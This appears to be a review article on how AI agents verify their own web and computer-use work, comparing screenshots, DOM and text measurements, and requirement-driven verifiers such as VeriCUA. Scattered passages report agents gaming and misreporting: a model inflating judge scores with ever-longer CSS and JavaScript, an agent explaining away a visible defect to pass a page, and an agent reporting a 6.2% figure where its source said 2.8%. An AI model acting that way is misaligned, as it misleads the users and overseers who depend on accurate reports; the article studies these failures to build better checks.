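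The team also let Codex query the application's logs, performance measurements and records of how requests moved through it. An engineer could ask it to make the service start in under 800 milliseconds, which it couldn't check from a screenshot. Codex could also record a video of a reported bug and another showing it fixed. Lopopolo cautions that this depends heavily on how the team built its repository and tools, and that others shouldn't expect the same without a similar investment.

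Codex's browser tool now offers much of this to ordinary users. In *I observed ChatGPT Web's DOM, communications, and API responses*, Nishimura tested the tool's full DevTools access on a live site, including DOM changes, network traffic, the contents of server replies, screenshots, PDFs, console logs and performance figures. Vaughan (2026) describes Codex's other mode, in which the agent operates a desktop from pixels alone, as slower and less reliable than the browser tool. So even an agent that should look at the rendered result may do better to operate the page through the DOM.

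Willison's tool, Rodney, is much smaller. It controls Chrome from the command line, so an agent can open a page, click, scroll, type, run JavaScript and read the accessibility tree. Its screenshot command saves an image file, which the agent has to open to see. In a session that Willison (2026) published, he asked Claude to test some new pages and use screenshots to check that the pages looked OK. Claude opened a local page, clicked the navigation menu, waited half a second and saved a screenshot. It then opened the file and reported that the menu now contained only "Debug" and "Log out".

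Rodney works with Showboat, which builds a document from an agent's notes, commands, command output and images so that a person can review the same evidence. *Two new Showboat tools* (Willison, 2026) added a command-line program for making charts. Willison's later *Have your agent record video demos of its work with shot-scraper video* introduced a tool that agents can use to record a browser session as video.

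Researchers have built similar feedback into their test environments. In *InteractWeb-Bench* (Wang, Hu and colleagues, 2026), an agent can choose a "Verify" action and write a list of features to inspect. The system clicks and scrolls through the page until it finds a fault, then returns a screenshot from that moment, the browser's error messages and an explanation of which criterion failed. The visual tester in *Coding with Eyes* (2026) follows the links and buttons that the task describes and compares the page with a reference image. Its instructions limit the comparison to layout, positions and styles, and exclude text and data.

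These systems operate the page because, as the Qwen Team points out, a single screenshot can't show a menu that opens on a click, a dialog box or content that appears on scrolling. In the team's system, a planning model receives the accessibility tree and other page information and writes a complete list of actions. A browser carries them out and records the screen, the DOM changes and the console output. A judging model then scores frames from the recording together with the source code. When the team trained a model with rewards from judges given only code and fixed screenshots, the model learned to raise its scores by writing increasingly long CSS and JavaScript. This did not happen with the interactive judge.

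### Would better tests find the same faults?

A well-written test would have caught most of the faults on the checkout page, provided that it ran in a real browser.

| Fault | Text query that can find it | What the answer leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Overridden style | The button's computed colour | Whether the colour suits the page |
| Displaced element | Its coordinates and the topmost element at its centre | Whether an overlap is deliberate |
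| Missing image or font | The image's natural width; the loaded fonts | Whether the substitute text still fits |
| Overflow on a phone | The width of the content and of the window | Whether the hidden part matters |
| Faulty canvas or 3D drawing | The data and settings given to the drawing code | Most of what the user sees |

Wanscher and colleagues provide good evidence for the objection. After their trials with unchecked edits, they built a program that audits a page in a real browser, applies a proposed style change, audits the page again and keeps the change only if the number of violations has fallen. Without needing a model to look at a picture, the program found all 57 violations they had planted, raised no false alarms and rejected all 126 harmful changes.

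For faults that somebody has anticipated and can define exactly, the objection shows that the agent does not need to look at an image of the page. The agent must still run the page in a real browser, because source code and a simulated browser would have been insufficient.

The objection is weaker for faults that nobody anticipated. The program's checks covered all the kinds of violation among the 57, so the perfect score shows only that the checks work on those kinds. Wanscher and colleagues cite evidence that automated accessibility checkers catch only a fraction of real barriers. A general search for faults also has to separate them from normal design. On a page with 200 visible elements, a computer can quickly check all 19,900 pairs for overlap, but designers often put text over a photograph or a badge over an icon on purpose. Somebody would have to write rules for all the acceptable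 cases. A person glancing at the page would notice that the Pay button was missing, and a capable VLM might too.

Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that tests are no longer independent evidence when an AI system generates both the tests and the code. The agent that built the Pay button assumed that a button in the DOM was visible, and its test rested on the same assumption. The browser's picture does not depend on that assumption, although the agent could still misread the picture. *Position* recommends visual previews partly because people who can't program can judge them.

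An agent may miss a visual defect even when a text query returns the right evidence. Hong and colleagues describe an agent, running Claude Opus 4.7, that tested a countdown made of flipping cards. A missing style rule left parts of two neighbouring digits visible at once. The agent read eight digit fragments instead of the intended four, but decided that the cards were mid-flip. It passed the page after confirming that the animation ran. A screenshot of the cards at rest would have shown the malformed digits. A strict test requiring four fragments would also have revealed the problem, if the agent had waited for the animation to stop and had not explained the failure away.

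Looking at the rendered page can't replace the other tests either, because a page can look right and still charge the wrong amount. The Qwen Team broke 671 web development tasks into checklists averaging 25.9 items. Only 13.3% of the items concerned visual quality and 12.9% layout, while 37.7% concerned function and 19.0% content.

Some systems therefore use rules to check for faults that rules can define, and screenshots for the rest. The system in *Editable Visual Design* (2026) first runs scripted checks for overflow, failed downloads and a malformed DOM, then gives a screenshot to a VLM, which judges balance, alignment and readability against the intended design. In *Agentic manual testing*, Willison has agents write permanent automated tests for the faults they find by using the software. After seeing the banner in a screenshot, the shop's agent could add the query for the topmost element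 to its tests, which would catch the same fault without another screenshot.

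## The case for checking text and program state

People who prefer text checks want agents to rely on queries like the one for the topmost element wherever they can. The agent, or whoever sets it up, works out what could go wrong, finds a value that would reveal the problem, and has a program compare that value with the correct one. The query returns the same result every time it runs on the same page, while a model may describe the same screenshot in two different ways. The result is also text, which most language models still handle better than images.

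Some people who hold this view, such as Chromium's developers and most of the Spotify teams, know screens very well. The argument applies to anything a program can read or measure, including a row in a database or the diameter of a drilled hole. It also applies to much of what people see, because measuring can sometimes settle a question about appearance that looking can't.

### Grey text on white

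For example, the Web Content Accessibility Guidelines (WCAG), published by the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), require a colour contrast ratio of at least 4.5:1 between ordinary text and its background. The figure comes from research on eyesight, according to W3C's *Understanding SC 1.4.3 Contrast (Minimum) (Level AA)*. Older standards set a minimum of 3:1 for people with normal vision. People with 20/40 vision, which is typical at about age 80, need roughly 1.5 times as much contrast, and 3 × 1.5 = 4.5.

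Suppose the agent writes the delivery notice on the checkout page in the grey #777777 on a white background. W3C's *Technique G18* sets out the calculation. In this grey, red, green and blue all have the value 119 out of 255, or 0.4667. These values don't rise in proportion to the light a screen gives off, so the first step converts each one to a linear scale. For red:

R = ((0.4667 + 0.055) / 1.055)^2.4 = 0.1845

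Green and blue come out the same. The relative luminance L is a weighted sum of the three:

L = 0.2126 × R + 0.7152 × G + 0.0722 × B

The weights add up to 1, so L is 0.1845 for this grey. White has a luminance of 1. With L1 as the lighter colour and L2 as the darker, the contrast ratio is

(L1 + 0.05) / (L2 + 0.05) = 1.05 / 0.2345 = 4.48

The 0.05 allows for stray light on the screen. The notice fails by 0.02. If the agent makes each colour channel one level darker (#767676), the ratio rises to 4.54 and the notice passes. The formula always distinguishes the two greys, but hardly anyone could tell them apart by eye, and a vision-language model is unlikely to do so reliably from a screenshot.

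Accessibility checkers nevertheless used to disagree about this grey. Of the eight tools listed in MacDonald's *WCAG reaches consensus on threshold colours*, three failed #777777 and five passed it because they rounded its contrast ratio of 4.48 up to 4.5. W3C's working group agreed in October 2016 that 4.5 is a threshold and that tools may not round. The U.S. Access Board's *8. Contrast*, part of a federal baseline for accessibility testing, now advises testers to use only tools that don't round. So an exact measurement wasn't enough, because people still had to agree on what counted as a pass.

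W3C also advises testers to take the colours from the browser or the style sheets, not from the text as it appears on the screen. Although the standard is about what people can see, program state is the better source here because browsers smooth the edges of letters by blending the text colour into the background. A screenshot of the notice therefore contains many greys paler than #777777, and the mixture depends on the user's settings, so a check that sampled pixels could get several answers for one notice.

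Because of that preference, a notice can pass the check and still be hard to read. In a very thin font, the smoothing may leave few pixels at full strength, so the text looks much fainter than its nominal colour. W3C encourages designers to choose a thicker font or a higher contrast in such cases but doesn't require it.

### Text over a photograph

The formula needs one text colour and one background colour. If the shop prints "Free delivery" in white across a photograph, the background may contain thousands of colours. W3C's *Text has minimum contrast*, a rule for testing tools, uses the highest contrast between each character and the pixels around it. Suppose a white letter lies half over a dark tree (#333333) and half over a pale grey sky (#AAAAAA). Its contrast is 12.6:1 against the tree but 2.3:1 against the sky. The letter passes because the rule uses the higher ratio.

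Taking the highest value makes a failure conclusive, because if even the best pair of pixels has too little contrast, the text doesn't meet the requirement. A pass only means that the text needs further testing. When some pixels have enough contrast and others don't, W3C knows of "no clear method" for determining whether people can read the text. An agent could measure every pixel behind the letter, but without an oracle it still wouldn't know how many may fall short.

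Automated checkers therefore leave some cases undecided. Accessibility Insights, a set of testing tools, marks some text for a person to review. According to a GitHub bug report for the tool pa11y, the checker axe doesn't report on text that has a background image or that other elements obscure. If the background is a gradient, axe returns a notice that it couldn't determine the colour. The person who filed the report complained that pa11y listed these notices as errors. A text check is exact only if its log distinguishes failures from results the checker couldn't determine. An agent reading pa11y's log would try to repair text that might be fine or, if it ignored the notices, might pass text that nothing had checked.

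A designer can sometimes change a page so that a program can check its contrast by arithmetic. In one of W3C's examples, black text lies over a picture of a college campus, and the designer fogs the area behind the words with white. Black has a luminance of 0, so for a contrast ratio of at least 4.5, the luminance L1 of every background pixel must satisfy (L1 + 0.05) / 0.05 ≥ 4.5, or L1 ≥ 0.175. A program can test the darkest pixel in the fogged area without anyone having to judge how the photograph looks.

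### A list of differences for the whole page

Measurement can cover more than the two colours in a contrast check. *LiveWorkspace* (Xiao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) applies it to everything visible on a page. The system is for agents that write a web page to match a screenshot of a design. It turns the design and the agent's page into the same kind of structured description, uses a program to compare them, and gives the agent a list of the differences.

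The description groups visible elements into a hierarchy and lists each element's attributes, such as its position, size, text, colours and border. Its layout relations record how the elements in a group are arranged, for example in a column with gaps of 17 pixels. It leaves out HTML tags and CSS classes because two pages can look identical but have different code.

The system has only a screenshot of the design. Separate tools find the regions of the page, read its text and extract its colours and borders. A language model decides how the elements are grouped, and a program fills in the measurements. For the agent's page, the system runs the code in a browser and reads the DOM, the computed styles and the rendered geometry. It drops invisible elements and any containers that don't affect the appearance.

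The program then pairs up the elements. It matches those with the same text, choosing the nearest if there are several. Other elements match if the area their boxes share is at least half of the area they cover together. The list includes unmatched elements and differences that exceed a tolerance. A width or height may be off by 2 pixels or 5%, whichever is larger, so a Pay button designed to be 120 pixels wide can vary by 6 pixels before the program reports a difference. An element's centre may move 12 pixels, but colours must match exactly. In one example, a group of elements started 87 pixels from the left edge when it should have started at 51. The agent gets both numbers, so it doesn't have to judge by eye whether the group is too far to the right. The system also points to the code that probably produced each element.

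Xiao and colleagues had GPT-5.2, a model from December 2025, repair the same imperfect pages once with each kind of feedback. Only the feedback differed. In the table, "new defects" are design elements that the page showed correctly before the repair but not afterwards. The similarity score was 91.2 before any repair.

| Feedback | Discrepancies repaired | New defects per page | Similarity to the design |
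|---|---|---|---|
| Screenshots | 34.0% | 14.6 | 91.6 |
| Raw measurements of text, regions and colours | 41.2% | 13.7 | 89.8 |
| Description of the design | 9.9% | 1.3 | 90.9 |
| Descriptions of the design and the page | 11.8% | 2.4 | 90.0 |
| Both descriptions and the list of differences | 46.3% | 4.9 | 91.9 |
| The same, with code locations | 53.8% | 5.1 | 93.1 |

Text outperformed screenshots only when the model also received the computed list of differences. When it had to find the differences itself from the two descriptions, it repaired 11.8% of the discrepancies, about a third of the share it repaired with screenshots. The computed list raised this to 46.3%. When the model also received code locations, it repaired more than half and introduced 5.1 new defects per page, compared with 14.6 with screenshots. An agent that introduces nearly fifteen defects while fixing others may need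 several more rounds to repair them.

The first two measures are biased toward the system, though, because the program that writes the list also determines what counts as repaired or newly defective. An agent that works through the list is bound to do well on them. The similarity score comes from a separate evaluator, and on that score the full system leads screenshot feedback by only 1.5 points. In complete runs with up to three rounds of repair, it beat a version that used screenshots and the same number of model calls by 1.8 points on one set of pages and 2.0 on another. The gains are real, but much smaller than one would expect from the repair rates.

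Errors in the list can also mislead the agent. When Xiao and colleagues tested how well the system recovers a design from its screenshot, the text was exactly right in 93.3% of cases and the colour in 86.7%, but the size was within tolerance in only 41.2%. The agent may therefore get an instruction to resize something that is already the right size. In a manual audit of 250 elements, only 73.2% of the code locations led to a place where the agent could make the change without searching further.

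The experiment compared measuring the rendered result with looking at it, and measuring did better. This isn't a reason to skip rendering, because the description of the agent's page comes from the rendered page, and an agent with only the source code couldn't produce it.

Source code can obscure where items appear on the screen. In another experiment, Xiao and colleagues made 100 test cases, each with a page of three or four similar items whose order in the code differed from their order on the screen. The instruction identified an item by its visual position, such as the bottom one. The model changed the right item and left the others alone in 41% of cases when it edited the code directly, and in 93% when it used the structured description, which contains the rendered positions.

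The method also needs a design to compare with, and the shop's agent didn't have one. Xiao and colleagues did not test interactive behaviour or pages that adapt to different screen widths.

### Agents that operate software

In experiments, agents that use a computer also tend to do better with text, but most of these experiments measure how well an agent acts, not how well it checks its work. *Programming with Pixels* (Aggarwal and Welleck, 2026) tested agents in a code editor on 300 tasks of 15 kinds. When the agents could only look at the screen and use the mouse and keyboard, the best model, Claude Sonnet 4, scored 22.9%. With two added text tools, one for reading and editing files and one for running commands, it scored 50.7%. On a set of short programming exercises, the score rose from 25% to 100%.

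Much of this gain must come from how awkward it is to edit a file by clicking. But the agents also misread the screen. One reported that a settings field contained a particular value when the screen showed only search results, and another typed a number into the search bar, mistaking it for the field for that setting. An agent that makes such mistakes while working would presumably also make them while checking its work.

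The agents that had both kinds of tool chose between them according to the task. For the short exercises, they never used the screen. When they had to reproduce a web page from a picture, 87.5% of their calls used the screen, often to open a live preview and compare it with the picture. Aggarwal and Welleck then gave the agents ready-made commands for common editor functions, including live previews. The score on the web page tasks rose from 48.1% to 79.5%, although the experiment doesn't show how much of that came from the previews.

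These models are now old, and the advantage of text tools had already shrunk from 35.0 points with Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 27.8 points with Claude Sonnet 4, released seven months later.

In *WEBSERV*, Lu, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested more directly whether a screenshot adds anything to good text. Their agents operated copies of an online shop, a content management system and a code-hosting site. A program gave the agent each page's visible elements as text. The researchers then added a screenshot of the full page.

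| Tasks completed | Shop | Content management | Code hosting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4, text only | 42.2% | 48.6% | 50.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4, text and screenshot | 44.4% | 48.6% | 43.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, text only | 40.0% | 62.9% | 50.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, text and screenshot | 37.8% | 65.7% | 56.7% |

There were only 110 tasks, and none of these differences amounts to more than about two of them, so the experiment gives no good evidence that the screenshots helped or hurt.

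The text in this experiment already contained some information that people get by sight. The program marks an element as clickable if it is a standard control or link, or if its style turns the mouse pointer into a hand. When Lu and colleagues removed these marks and gave every element an identifier, so that the agent could no longer tell buttons from plain text, nearly all the scores fell. Claude Sonnet 4.5 dropped from 62.9% to 34.3% on the content management tasks, but hardly changed on the other two sites. So text can convey some of what a picture shows if somebody includes the visual cues. The program in *WEBSERV* doesn't include layout. It presents a grid of products as a flat list, so an agent reading the list couldn't tell whether the columns line up.

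*OpenWebRL* (Yang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) trained a small model to use live websites from screenshots. After each action, a program also sent the model a short message about what had happened, based on a comparison of the address, open tabs, scroll position and selected field before and after the action. One message warns that a field now contains "New York, NY", which differs from the text the model typed. Another reports that the page did not move when the model scrolled, perhaps because it had reached the end. Either problem would be easy to miss in a screenshot.

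When Yang and colleagues trained the model without these messages, its success rate fell by 5.2, 8.0 and 6.6 points on three sets of web tasks. Keeping a second, earlier screenshot in view had a smaller effect, changing the results by −1.9, +0.3 and −4.0 points.

When the agent clicks, the message names the element at the clicked coordinates. The program finds that element with the same topmost-element query that exposed the shop's banner. The agents in this experiment also always had the current screenshot, so the results support adding text to a screenshot but don't show that text can replace it.

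### The same words as a picture

When a check depends only on words or numbers, such as the order total, the agent can read them from the DOM or from a screenshot. Several studies have measured how much this choice matters. In *VISTA-Bench*, Liu, Feng and colleagues (2026) gave more than 30 models 1,500 questions, once as ordinary text and once as an image of the text. Most models did worse with the image, with scores falling by 1.6 points for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 11.7 for GPT-5.2. Very small type and handwriting-style fonts lowered scores further. *TokenSwap* (2026) replaced individual concepts in a question with images and found a gap of 13.5 points for one replacement and about 20 for several. The gap was smaller for models that reason before answering.

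Liu and colleagues attribute the gap mainly to weak perception. Sun, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Reading, Not Thinking*, found another cause. They examined more than 5,000 errors by seven models and concluded that the models mostly read the text well enough but then reasoned less about it. Given an image instead of text, most models skipped the intermediate steps and wrote answers 8.6 to 85 times shorter. Qwen3-VL-8B solved 93.6% of a set of school mathematics problems as text but 30.7% as images. Its score on the images rose to 94.8% when it first copied out the text and then solved the problem in a separate call.

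In the shop example, a model might read every price on the screenshot correctly and still approve a wrong total because it never added them up. Asking it to copy out the numbers first may help, but not with every model. GPT-5.2 solved 96.5% of the same problems from images, but only 68.2% when it had to transcribe them first.

The gap also varies widely between tests. Sun and colleagues found that GPT-5.2 lost 1.4 points on MMLU, a collection of exam questions, when the questions were images. When Liu and colleagues drew questions from the same collection, the model lost 13 points. Sun and colleagues also moved a model's accuracy by up to 38 points by changing only the font. The gap reversed with real pages from scientific papers. GPT-5.2 answered 77.3% of questions correctly from images of the pages and 51.9% from their text, even though the researchers had removed questions about tables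 and figures. They suggest that models have seen many such pages in training.

These results give an agent a reason to read the order total from the DOM when it can. They are a weaker argument against screenshots in general, because the best model in *VISTA-Bench* had almost closed the gap by early 2026. They also apply only to content that exists as both text and image. Researchers can't run the same comparison on whether a page looks crowded, because it has no text equivalent.

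### What a check costs

A narrow query gives the model very little to read. For example, an agent can ask which element is on top at the centre of the Pay button and get an answer a few words long. It can also put dozens of queries into one script that prints only the failures, so a page with no faults adds almost nothing to read.

Xiao and colleagues counted the tokens a model used to write first drafts of 50 pages. Tokens are the word fragments in which models process text, and providers usually charge by the token. In the direct method, GPT-5.2 received a screenshot of the design and wrote the code in one call. In the structured method, it first worked out the page's hierarchy, then wrote the code from a full description of the page.

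| Average per page | Screenshot | Structured description |
|---|---|---|
| Model calls | 1 | 2 |
| Input tokens | 1,260 | 7,510 |
| Output tokens | 1,240 | 2,810 |
| Time | 33.1 seconds | 42.1 seconds |

The structured method used six times as many input tokens and took about nine seconds longer, mainly because the tools that extract text, regions and colours took 10.2 seconds. These figures are for writing a page, not checking one, but they give an idea of the tokens and time each kind of evidence requires. The whole screenshot request, including the instructions, used 1,260 tokens. If a query and its answer take 100 tokens, an agent could run about twelve queries with that many tokens. It could not read a complete description of the page within the same limit, because the call that passed the description to the model averaged 5,320 input tokens.

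Some of this processing doesn't have to be repeated. Over five rounds of repair, the system used 15,774 input tokens per page when it kept its description of the design, and 27,505 when it rebuilt the description each time. Keeping the description also produced slightly better pages.

Text also uses many tokens when an agent reads every page in full. In Lu and colleagues' training runs, a task took an average of 11 turns and 77,000 tokens, or 7,000 per turn, including the model's own reasoning. Images can even use fewer tokens than text. Sun and colleagues cite work in which converting long texts into images halved the token count.

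Keeping screenshots uses a lot of context and computing time. Yang and colleagues note that a 30-step task can exceed a 64,000-token limit if every screenshot stays in the model's context. In their experiment, retaining two screenshots instead of one increased training from about 240 to 400 GPU hours. Their agent therefore discards each screenshot after one step but keeps all the text messages, which take up little space and still record what every earlier action did.

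## The case for choosing the evidence by requirement

People who hold the third position list what the work must achieve, then look for the evidence that can settle each item, rather than starting from pictures or from text. *Evidence-First Agentic Verification* (Sanayei, Dumitru and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which a user asks an agent to track February's spending and update a report on savings for a house. The agent replies that it has updated the report. The example has 51 recorded events and 30 requirements, three of which need different evidence.

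One requirement is that the stored savings goal be $20,000, which a verifier can read from the saved data. Another is that the agent consult the user's Chase account before reporting a total. Only the trace shows this, because looking at an account doesn't change the final state. The third is that the report's total for Amazon purchases match the account data. The report's total was $1,147, but the account data in the trace showed $1,832.48. A verifier needs both the report and the account data to detect this mismatch.

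None of these three requirements needs a screenshot, but others do, such as the requirement that the report's chart be readable. A judge that works only from the evidence it is given can't fetch what is missing. *Agent-as-a-Judge*, a survey of judges that gather their own evidence, makes this its main objection to "passive" judges. *AJ-Bench* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested the alternative on 155 tasks involving search, data systems and graphical interfaces. Judges with tools consistently did better than judges without them, but still had substantial problems.

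### How VeriCUA checks a saved note

VeriCUA, the verifier by Sun and colleagues at Google and the University of Hong Kong, checks the work of agents that operate phones and computers. It starts after the agent has finished, and it can read the machine but not change it. Suppose a user asks an agent to save the note "Call the bank on Friday" on a phone, and the agent reports that it has done so.

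VeriCUA first inspects the phone, listing the installed apps, the relevant folders and the structure of any databases it can open. The user's instruction doesn't include this information, and without it a verifier would have to guess where the app keeps its notes.

A language model then turns the instruction into requirements for the final state, for example that one new note exists and contains the requested words. To tell which notes are new, VeriCUA can compare the app's storage with a record made before the agent began. The model marks each requirement as hard or soft, and the task fails if a hard requirement isn't met. VeriCUA uses the folder it found only as a place to look, so a note saved in another valid location also counts.

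For each hard requirement, the model writes two checks that gather evidence in different ways where possible. It can take a screenshot, enlarge part of it, read the list of elements on the screen, or read files, databases and settings. It decides what to do next based on the results. For example, if the screen shows "Call the bank on Friday", the note has the right words, but the app may not have saved them, so VeriCUA then queries the database.

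The program that runs the checks labels each result, so the model can't decide how much a result counts. A file read, or a screenshot taken after the agent pressed "Save", is *attested* evidence because it shows the state of the task. The agent's message that it saved the note and a screenshot taken before it pressed the button are only *asserted* evidence. Asserted evidence can suggest where to look but can't confirm that a requirement was met. The program also records whether a reading came from something stored or from something temporary, like the screen, and rejects any finding that cites a check that never ran.

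Fixed rules then produce the verdict. One attested reading from storage is enough to confirm a requirement, but two separate checks must contradict it before VeriCUA marks it as unmet. Otherwise, the requirement's status remains unknown. The run succeeds if every hard requirement is met and fails if any is unmet. For example, the run passes if the database contains the note and fails if the note is missing from both the database and the app's own list. If the app encrypts its storage and VeriCUA can read the words only from the screen, VeriCUA abstains.

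Abstention makes sense when the verdicts will be used to train other agents. An agent rewarded for a note it never saved may learn to skip saving, whereas discarding an uncertain run wastes only that run. Sanayei and colleagues' verifier instead marks as unmet any requirement it can't settle within its budget. For the shop owner with the new checkout page, an abstention helps only if somebody then looks at the page.

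### What VeriCUA gained by choosing

Sun and colleagues tested VeriCUA on phone apps (AndroidWorld), desktop software (OSWorld) and scientific programs (ScienceBoard). Each benchmark's own checking programs determined whether a run had succeeded, and an abstention by the verifier counted as a rejection. "Failed runs accepted" is the share of unsuccessful runs that the verifier passed.

| Test | Accuracy, VLM judge | Accuracy, VeriCUA | Failed runs accepted, VLM judge | Failed runs accepted, VeriCUA | Runs VeriCUA decided |
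|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AndroidWorld | 78.4% | 90.5% | 15.4% | 7.7% | 82% |
| OSWorld | 73.4% | 79.5% | 27.9% | 13.9% | 78% |
| ScienceBoard | 71.6% | 86.4% | 24.8% | 5.4% | 70% |

In one AndroidWorld run, the agent recorded three videos when the user had asked for one. The VLM judge accepted the run, but VeriCUA found the extra videos in the phone's media storage.

The comparison somewhat favours VeriCUA. The VLM judge saw only the instruction and the final screenshot, and had to answer in one word. Counting abstentions as rejections also reduces the number of failed runs accepted, but it means rejecting some successful ones. On OSWorld, VeriCUA recognised 71.3% of the successful runs and the VLM judge 75.0%. But some of VeriCUA's apparent mistakes were errors in the benchmark. Of the 28 OSWorld runs that VeriCUA accepted and the benchmark marked as failed, about 18 had succeeded.

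Two further experiments test the choice of evidence more directly. In the first, VeriCUA decided 45% of the AndroidWorld runs when it could use only the screen. When it could also use code tools to read files and databases, it decided 82%, and its accuracy rose from 77.0% to 90.5%. It wrongly accepted three runs in each version. Every additional correct decision from the code tools relied on a file or an app's stored data.

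The second experiment went in the other direction, on a set of AndroidWorld runs chosen largely because they were hard to judge. VeriCUA checked each run three times with code and text descriptions of the screen, then once more with screenshots and image files. With this visual pass, its agreement with the benchmark and the share of runs it decided both rose to 87%. The visual pass also helped when Sun and colleagues compared equal numbers of passes, so the gain didn't come just from having an extra one.

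Recordings of web tasks show a similar pattern. From screenshots alone, VeriCUA settled 33% of the runs by its own rules and used a quick initial judgement for the rest. Adding accessibility trees, which describe the pages as text, raised that share to 75%, while overall accuracy stayed at 80.0%. With the trees alone, it settled 85%, but accuracy fell to 76.7%.

A better model can replace some of this procedure. VeriCUA running on Gemini 3 Flash was right on 87.2% of 1,019 recorded runs that people had labelled. A single call to the same model scored 87.0%, and a single call to the stronger Claude Opus 4.8 scored 89.7%. VeriCUA helped more on the 284 hardest runs, where it scored 70.4%, compared with 57.0% for the single Gemini call and 69.7% for the Opus call. These recordings contained screenshots and the agent's log but no files or databases to query, so VeriCUA had little evidence to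 choose from. The case for choosing evidence by requirement therefore rests mainly on the live tests.

VeriCUA used about 39,000 tokens and 97 seconds per run to check a live phone. On the recordings, it used 345,000 to 378,000 tokens, about ten times as many as three simpler judges combined.

### Matching each criterion to its screenshots

A verifier that has only screenshots still has to choose among them. A web task can produce dozens, and the one that matters may be in the middle. Two widely used judges choose differently. WebVoyager gives its judge all the screenshots, or the last 30 if there are too many, along with the agent's final answer. WebJudge first lists the key points of the task, then scores each screenshot for relevance and keeps the best. It adds the agent's action history but leaves out the final answer, which the agent may have made up.

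*The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents* (Rosset, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) describes the Universal Verifier, a system developed at Microsoft that selects screenshots separately for each criterion. A model writes the criteria from the task, without seeing what the agent did, and then scores every screenshot against each criterion. In one task, the agent had to find the best men's face wash according to *GQ* or *Men's Health* and go through the steps to purchase it on Amazon. The tenth screenshot scored 10 for identifying the product and 0 for the purchase, and the last screenshot had the reverse scores.

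For each criterion, the verifier keeps a handful of the highest-scoring screenshots and prefers later ones in a tie, since they are more likely to show the current state. It scores the criteria first from the agent's recorded actions, then with the screenshots. If the screenshots contradict the agent's claims, the screenshots take precedence. This exposed an agent that reported a 6.2% improvement from a research paper, although the abstract it had opened gave 2.8%. A typical run with 47 screenshots took 65 model calls.

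To compare the judges, Rosset and colleagues built CUAVerifierBench, a set of 246 web runs by a small Microsoft agent. Microsoft's annotators labelled 140, and annotators managed by the company Browserbase labelled the other 106. The table gives the Microsoft figure first and the Browserbase figure second.

| Judge and model | Failed runs accepted | Successful runs rejected |
|---|---|---|
| WebVoyager, GPT-4o | 45%, 60% | 24%, 12% |
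| WebVoyager, GPT-5.2 | 10%, 28% | 44%, 18% |
| WebJudge, o4-mini | 22%, 40% | 33%, 12% |
| WebJudge, GPT-5.2 | 7%, 26% | 57%, 29% |
| Universal Verifier, GPT-5.2 | 1%, 8% | 32%, 31% |

Rosset and colleagues attribute the improvement to their design rather than the model. The table only partly supports this. Giving WebVoyager a newer model without changing its method cut its acceptance of failed runs from 45% to 10% and from 60% to 28%, more than half of the way to the Universal Verifier's figures. But on the Microsoft runs, the newer model also made both older judges reject many more successful runs, and the Universal Verifier did better than either on both measures. It still rejected nearly a third of the successful runs, which would be a nuisance for a developer who had to review each rejection.

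### Cheap checks first

A verifier that can gather several kinds of evidence has to decide which to gather first. Zhang and colleagues' survey of systems that turn images into code finds that checks usually run from the least to the most demanding. Suppose a fixed check takes one second, a VLM review takes 30, and one page in five fails the fixed check. If the failed pages skip the VLM review, the average is 1 + 0.8 × 30 = 25 seconds per page instead of 30. With these timings, the fixed check saves time as long as it stops more than one page in 30.

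*WebGen-R1* (2026), which trains models to build websites, checks a site's files before opening a browser. If a required file is missing or a configuration file is invalid, it stops without rendering or scoring the page. *AesCode* (2026) runs six fixed checks on the rendered page and its screenshot. It lowers a page's execution score for each uncaught JavaScript error, to 0.67 after one and 0.30 after three. A serious failure, such as a blank page, stops the later checks.

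Even "blank" needs a definition. *AesCode* treats a page as blank if the variance of its grey levels is below 8 and fewer than 0.5% of its pixels are dark. A white page with pale grey letters (#AAAAAA) covering 0.1% of its pixels has a variance of about 7.2, so it would count as blank despite the text. If the pale text were intended, the rule would raise a false alarm, and a VLM placed after the rule would have no opportunity to correct it.

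After its static checks, *WebVibe* (2026) tests each page by using it. A browser finds each control by the label or page region that a person would see and clicks it. A link passes only if it leads to the expected page and heading and the Back button returns to where it started. A search box or filter must produce both a visible change and the right content, because a filter for shoes might rearrange the products and still show hats. This guards against a problem Zhang and colleagues found across several benchmarks, where pages that closely resembled their designs still failed about half to four-fifths of the interactions tested.

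*Agentic Reward Modeling* (Cui, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes a verifier for computer-using agents that first looks at the final screenshot and a summary of the agent's actions. If these aren't enough to reach a verdict, it retrieves earlier screenshots. It runs commands, executes code or operates the software itself only after that. On desktop tasks done by Claude Sonnet 4.5, its verdicts agreed with human labels 92.9% of the time, compared with 84.7% for the best judge that only read the recording.

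They also removed parts of the system and measured its agreement with the benchmark's own scripts. Agreement was 83.1% for the full version and 80.8% without the prescribed order. Removing commands and code lowered agreement by only 1.1 points from the full version, while removing the ability to operate the software lowered it by 3.7. A verifier that can click can also check stored data by closing the note, reopening it and seeing whether the words are still there. This may explain why removing commands and code made little difference here, even though VeriCUA gained a lot from reading files.

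Ending the check after the first screenshot is risky. A missing file is enough to reject a website, but a website with all its files may still not work. Cui and colleagues let their verifier judge success as well as failure from the final screenshot alone, so it could pass a note that was never saved. The high overall agreement suggests that the verifier usually continues checking when it should.

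### Results that people can judge

Some requirements have no good automatic check, and others are matters of taste. For these, Wang and colleagues propose in *Position* that an agent choose what to show a person based on the task and the person's expertise. For a web page, it would show the page itself so that people can judge the design at a glance. For a program that cleans data, it might write a short summary of the main steps, including how it handled missing values. An experienced developer may want to inspect the code instead.

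This is a proposal, and Wang and colleagues leave open how much information people can take in before their judgement suffers, and when an agent should check something itself instead of asking. They suggest measuring success by how often people's verdicts on an agent's output are correct. By that measure, a beautiful preview that leads users to accept a broken page would score badly.

*Editable Visual Design* records each design stage and its output, from the first plan to the final repairs. A user who dislikes a poster can see whether the illustration or the layout went wrong and intervene at that stage. The evidence for this is limited to examples, because the developers found no good way to score how a poster looks or how easy it is to edit.

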